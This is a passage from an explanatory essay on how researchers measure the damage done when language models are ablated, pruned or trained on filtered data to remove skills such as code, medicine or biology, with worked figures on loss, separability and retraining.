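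Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, report an even larger figure. When they removed medical tokens from the training text of a model with 1.8 billion weights, its loss on medical articles matched that of an ordinary model trained with 7,000 times less compute. Removing whole documents gave a factor of about 30. Their models spanned a much narrower range of compute than 7,000 to one, so the 7,000 figure also seems to depend on extending the curve.

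Rathi and Radford tested their models on questions as well as measuring loss, because one of their methods leaves medical tokens out of the training loss. The filtered models scored about as badly as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable drop in other subjects. Their answers to common health questions were about ten times less correct. Here, a large compute penalty went with a real loss of ability. But these models had never learned the medicine, whereas an ablated model loses some of the parts it used for a skill it had already learned.

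### A damaged model is not a smaller model

Equivalent compute measures how much an ablation worsens a model's predictions, but it doesn't show what the model can no longer do. After an ablation, a rise in loss from 2.00 to 2.04 nats could come entirely from 2% of the tokens, such as those that depend on recalling facts. An intact model with a loss of 2.04 nats would probably be slightly worse than the original model at most things, but not much worse at any of them.

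Shilov and colleagues offer a better comparison for a single skill. They trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish, and tried to confine the Spanish to parts that they could remove. In one run they left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled, so that it could affect any part of the model. They then trained ordinary models on all the English and varying amounts of Spanish. After the ablation, the first model's loss on Spanish matched that of an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens. Because the ordinary models differed only in how much Spanish they were trained on, this comparison measures the damage to Spanish without treating the ablated model as weaker in general.

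Average loss can hide a large drop in particular abilities, as compressed models show. To make models cheaper to run, developers remove some of the weights or store them with fewer digits. For a long time, they mostly used perplexity to check that the model had kept all its abilities. Jaiswal and colleagues (2023) tested compressed models on tasks that require a lot of knowledge. Some pruned models did much worse after losing only 25–30% of their weights, although judging by perplexity, they could have been pruned considerably further.

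Shrinking a model can also damage some abilities more than others. Jin and colleagues (2023) found that making a model more than 30% smaller clearly hurt its recall of facts from training, while its ability to use information in the prompt, including learning from examples there, largely survived reductions of 60–70%. This held both for pruned models and for smaller models trained from scratch. A pruned model may therefore resemble a smaller trained one fairly well when the pruning isn't aimed at a particular skill. There is less reason to expect this after selective pruning, which does target a particular skill.

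Accuracy can also stay the same when a model's behavior changes. Dutta and colleagues (2024) found that compressed models often kept about the same accuracy while changing many of their answers, because about as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right. If compression makes 60 of its right answers wrong and corrects 60 of its wrong ones, the score is still 700, but 12% of the answers have switched between right and wrong.

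Ablation can improve a model's predictions on some tokens and worsen them on others, and these effects can cancel out in the average loss. Researchers can detect them by comparing the intact and ablated models one prediction at a time, for example with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their outputs. This divergence measures how much the predictions changed, but not whether they became worse.

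### Separability in models that still work

Splitting up the area score makes the case for judging separability only while the loss is close to the original clearer. The two published points for the largest OPT model give a separability of 63%. About 10 of those 63 points come from the part of the pruning trajectory where the model loses no more than 5% of its accuracy on general text. About 41 come from the part where it loses between 5% and 20%, and the remaining 12 come from models that have lost more than 20%. About five-sixths of the score therefore describes models that few people would want to use.

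A stricter score could fix a limit on the damage to general text and ask how much of the skill is gone at that point. If $r$ is the share of accuracy lost on the retain set and $f$ the share lost on the forget set, then

$$\text{restricted separability} = \frac{f - r}{1 - r}$$

is 0 when both lose equally and 1 when the skill disappears completely. With a 5% limit, the OPT model had lost about 35% of its accuracy on code, so its score is $(0.35 - 0.05)/0.95$, or 32%. This is half the area score, and slightly below the 37% that the exponential null model scores by the same measure.

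It matters what the 5% refers to. OPT-1.3B, the smaller related model, had a loss of 2.52 nats on general text before pruning. For a model with that loss, three possible 5% limits are very different on the GPT-3 curve:

| Limit | Allowed rise in loss (nats) | Equivalent compute lost |
|---|---|---|
| Loss may rise by 5% | 0.126 | 64% |
| Perplexity may rise by 5% | 0.049 | 33% |
| Compute may fall by 5% | 0.006 | 5% |

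A 5% fall in top-1 accuracy has no fixed place in this table, because accuracy depends only on which token ranks first.

The pruning that doubled the largest OPT model's perplexity on general text falls well outside all three limits. Starting from 2.52 nats, doubling perplexity is equivalent to losing more than 99% of the compute if we assume no irreducible loss, or about 98% if we use Chinchilla's value for it. The larger model probably started from a lower loss, which would make the equivalent reduction in compute even larger. The ablation after gradient routing carried a penalty of only 5% on general knowledge, but researchers had trained that much smaller model to keep biology separate.

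### How precise does the claim need to be?

The claim that certain neurons handle code can be true at one level of precision and false at another. If removing them destroys most of the model's ability to predict code and doubles its perplexity on everything else, they are code neurons in a rough sense. Someone who cares about changes of 0.01 nats would say they contribute to almost everything the model predicts. Both descriptions are right, so a report of an ablation should state how large a change in loss it treats as negligible.

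The same problem arises when researchers use loss to judge an explanation of a network. A model that gives 50,000 tokens equal probability has a loss of 10.8 nats. Suppose the real model has a loss of 2.0, and a simple table of which words tend to follow which has a loss of 4.5. The table accounts for 72% of the improvement over guessing, but it explains almost nothing that makes the model interesting. Requiring a perfect match would also be a mistake, because researchers would then have to account for every quotation the model had memorised, including ones that matter for only a handful of documents.

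Researchers can set a sensible baseline for comparison by weakening the whole model in a way unrelated to the skill. They might use an earlier training checkpoint, or add noise to the weights until the loss matches that of the ablated model. If the ablated model can't write code but a weakened model with the same loss can, the ablation affected coding specifically. They could also repeat the ablation on models weakened by different amounts to see whether the result depends on fine details.

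No way of weakening a model is completely neutral. Checkpoints from early in training have learned common patterns but not rare ones, while adding noise may damage fragile computations before robust ones. A result that holds with both methods would be more convincing than one that holds with only one of them.

### When a large rise in loss exaggerates the damage

Loss can also make an ablation look more effective than it was. Suppose a model gives the correct code token a probability of 60%, other code tokens 35%, and ordinary words 5%. An ablation lowers the logit (the score before softmax) of every code token by 5. The correct token's probability falls to about 7%, and its loss rises from 0.51 to 2.64 nats. Yet the model still ranks the code tokens in the same order, and adding 5 back to their logits would restore its original predictions.

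Shilov and colleagues guarded against this kind of error. After each ablation, they trained one number for each token in the vocabulary, which the model adds to that token's score in every context. These numbers can correct a general bias against Spanish or biological words, but they can't supply knowledge of which word fits a particular sentence. The losses that remained after this correction are therefore better evidence of missing knowledge than the raw losses.

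They also checked whether a few terrible predictions had caused the high average loss on biology, and found that the ablation had made a broad range of tokens moderately harder to predict. This makes a superficial failure less likely. However, they acknowledge that loss may not reflect performance on real tasks, and their models were too small to be tested for dangerous knowledge.

Damage to the format of answers can also look like lost knowledge. Pochinkov and Schoots ask whether pruning for code removes knowledge of programming or only the ability to handle text laid out like code. Their over-pruned Llama model scored zero on MMLU, far below guessing, which suggests that it had stopped giving valid answers. The score is therefore weak evidence of how much knowledge the model retained. The pruned mathematics model is a clearer case of a skill surviving damage to the output, because it still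 solved over two-thirds of the problems despite getting stuck in repetition in nearly all its answers.

A model can also pass a test of removal just because it is broken. The same Llama model produced no comments above the toxicity threshold, but its text was garbled.

Retraining helps to distinguish missing knowledge from knowledge that the model can't express. Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned their models on a mixture of biology and other articles until the loss on biology matched that of an ordinary model. This took 350 steps for the ablated model, the same as for the model that had never seen biology or the related subjects. It took only 50 for a model treated with RMU, which changes a trained model's internal responses to unwanted text, so RMU had apparently left most of the knowledge in place. Some of the damage from ablation may also have been superficial, because the ablated model's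 loss on biology fell faster at first than that of a filtered model that was equally good at general knowledge. After that, the two recovered at about the same rate.
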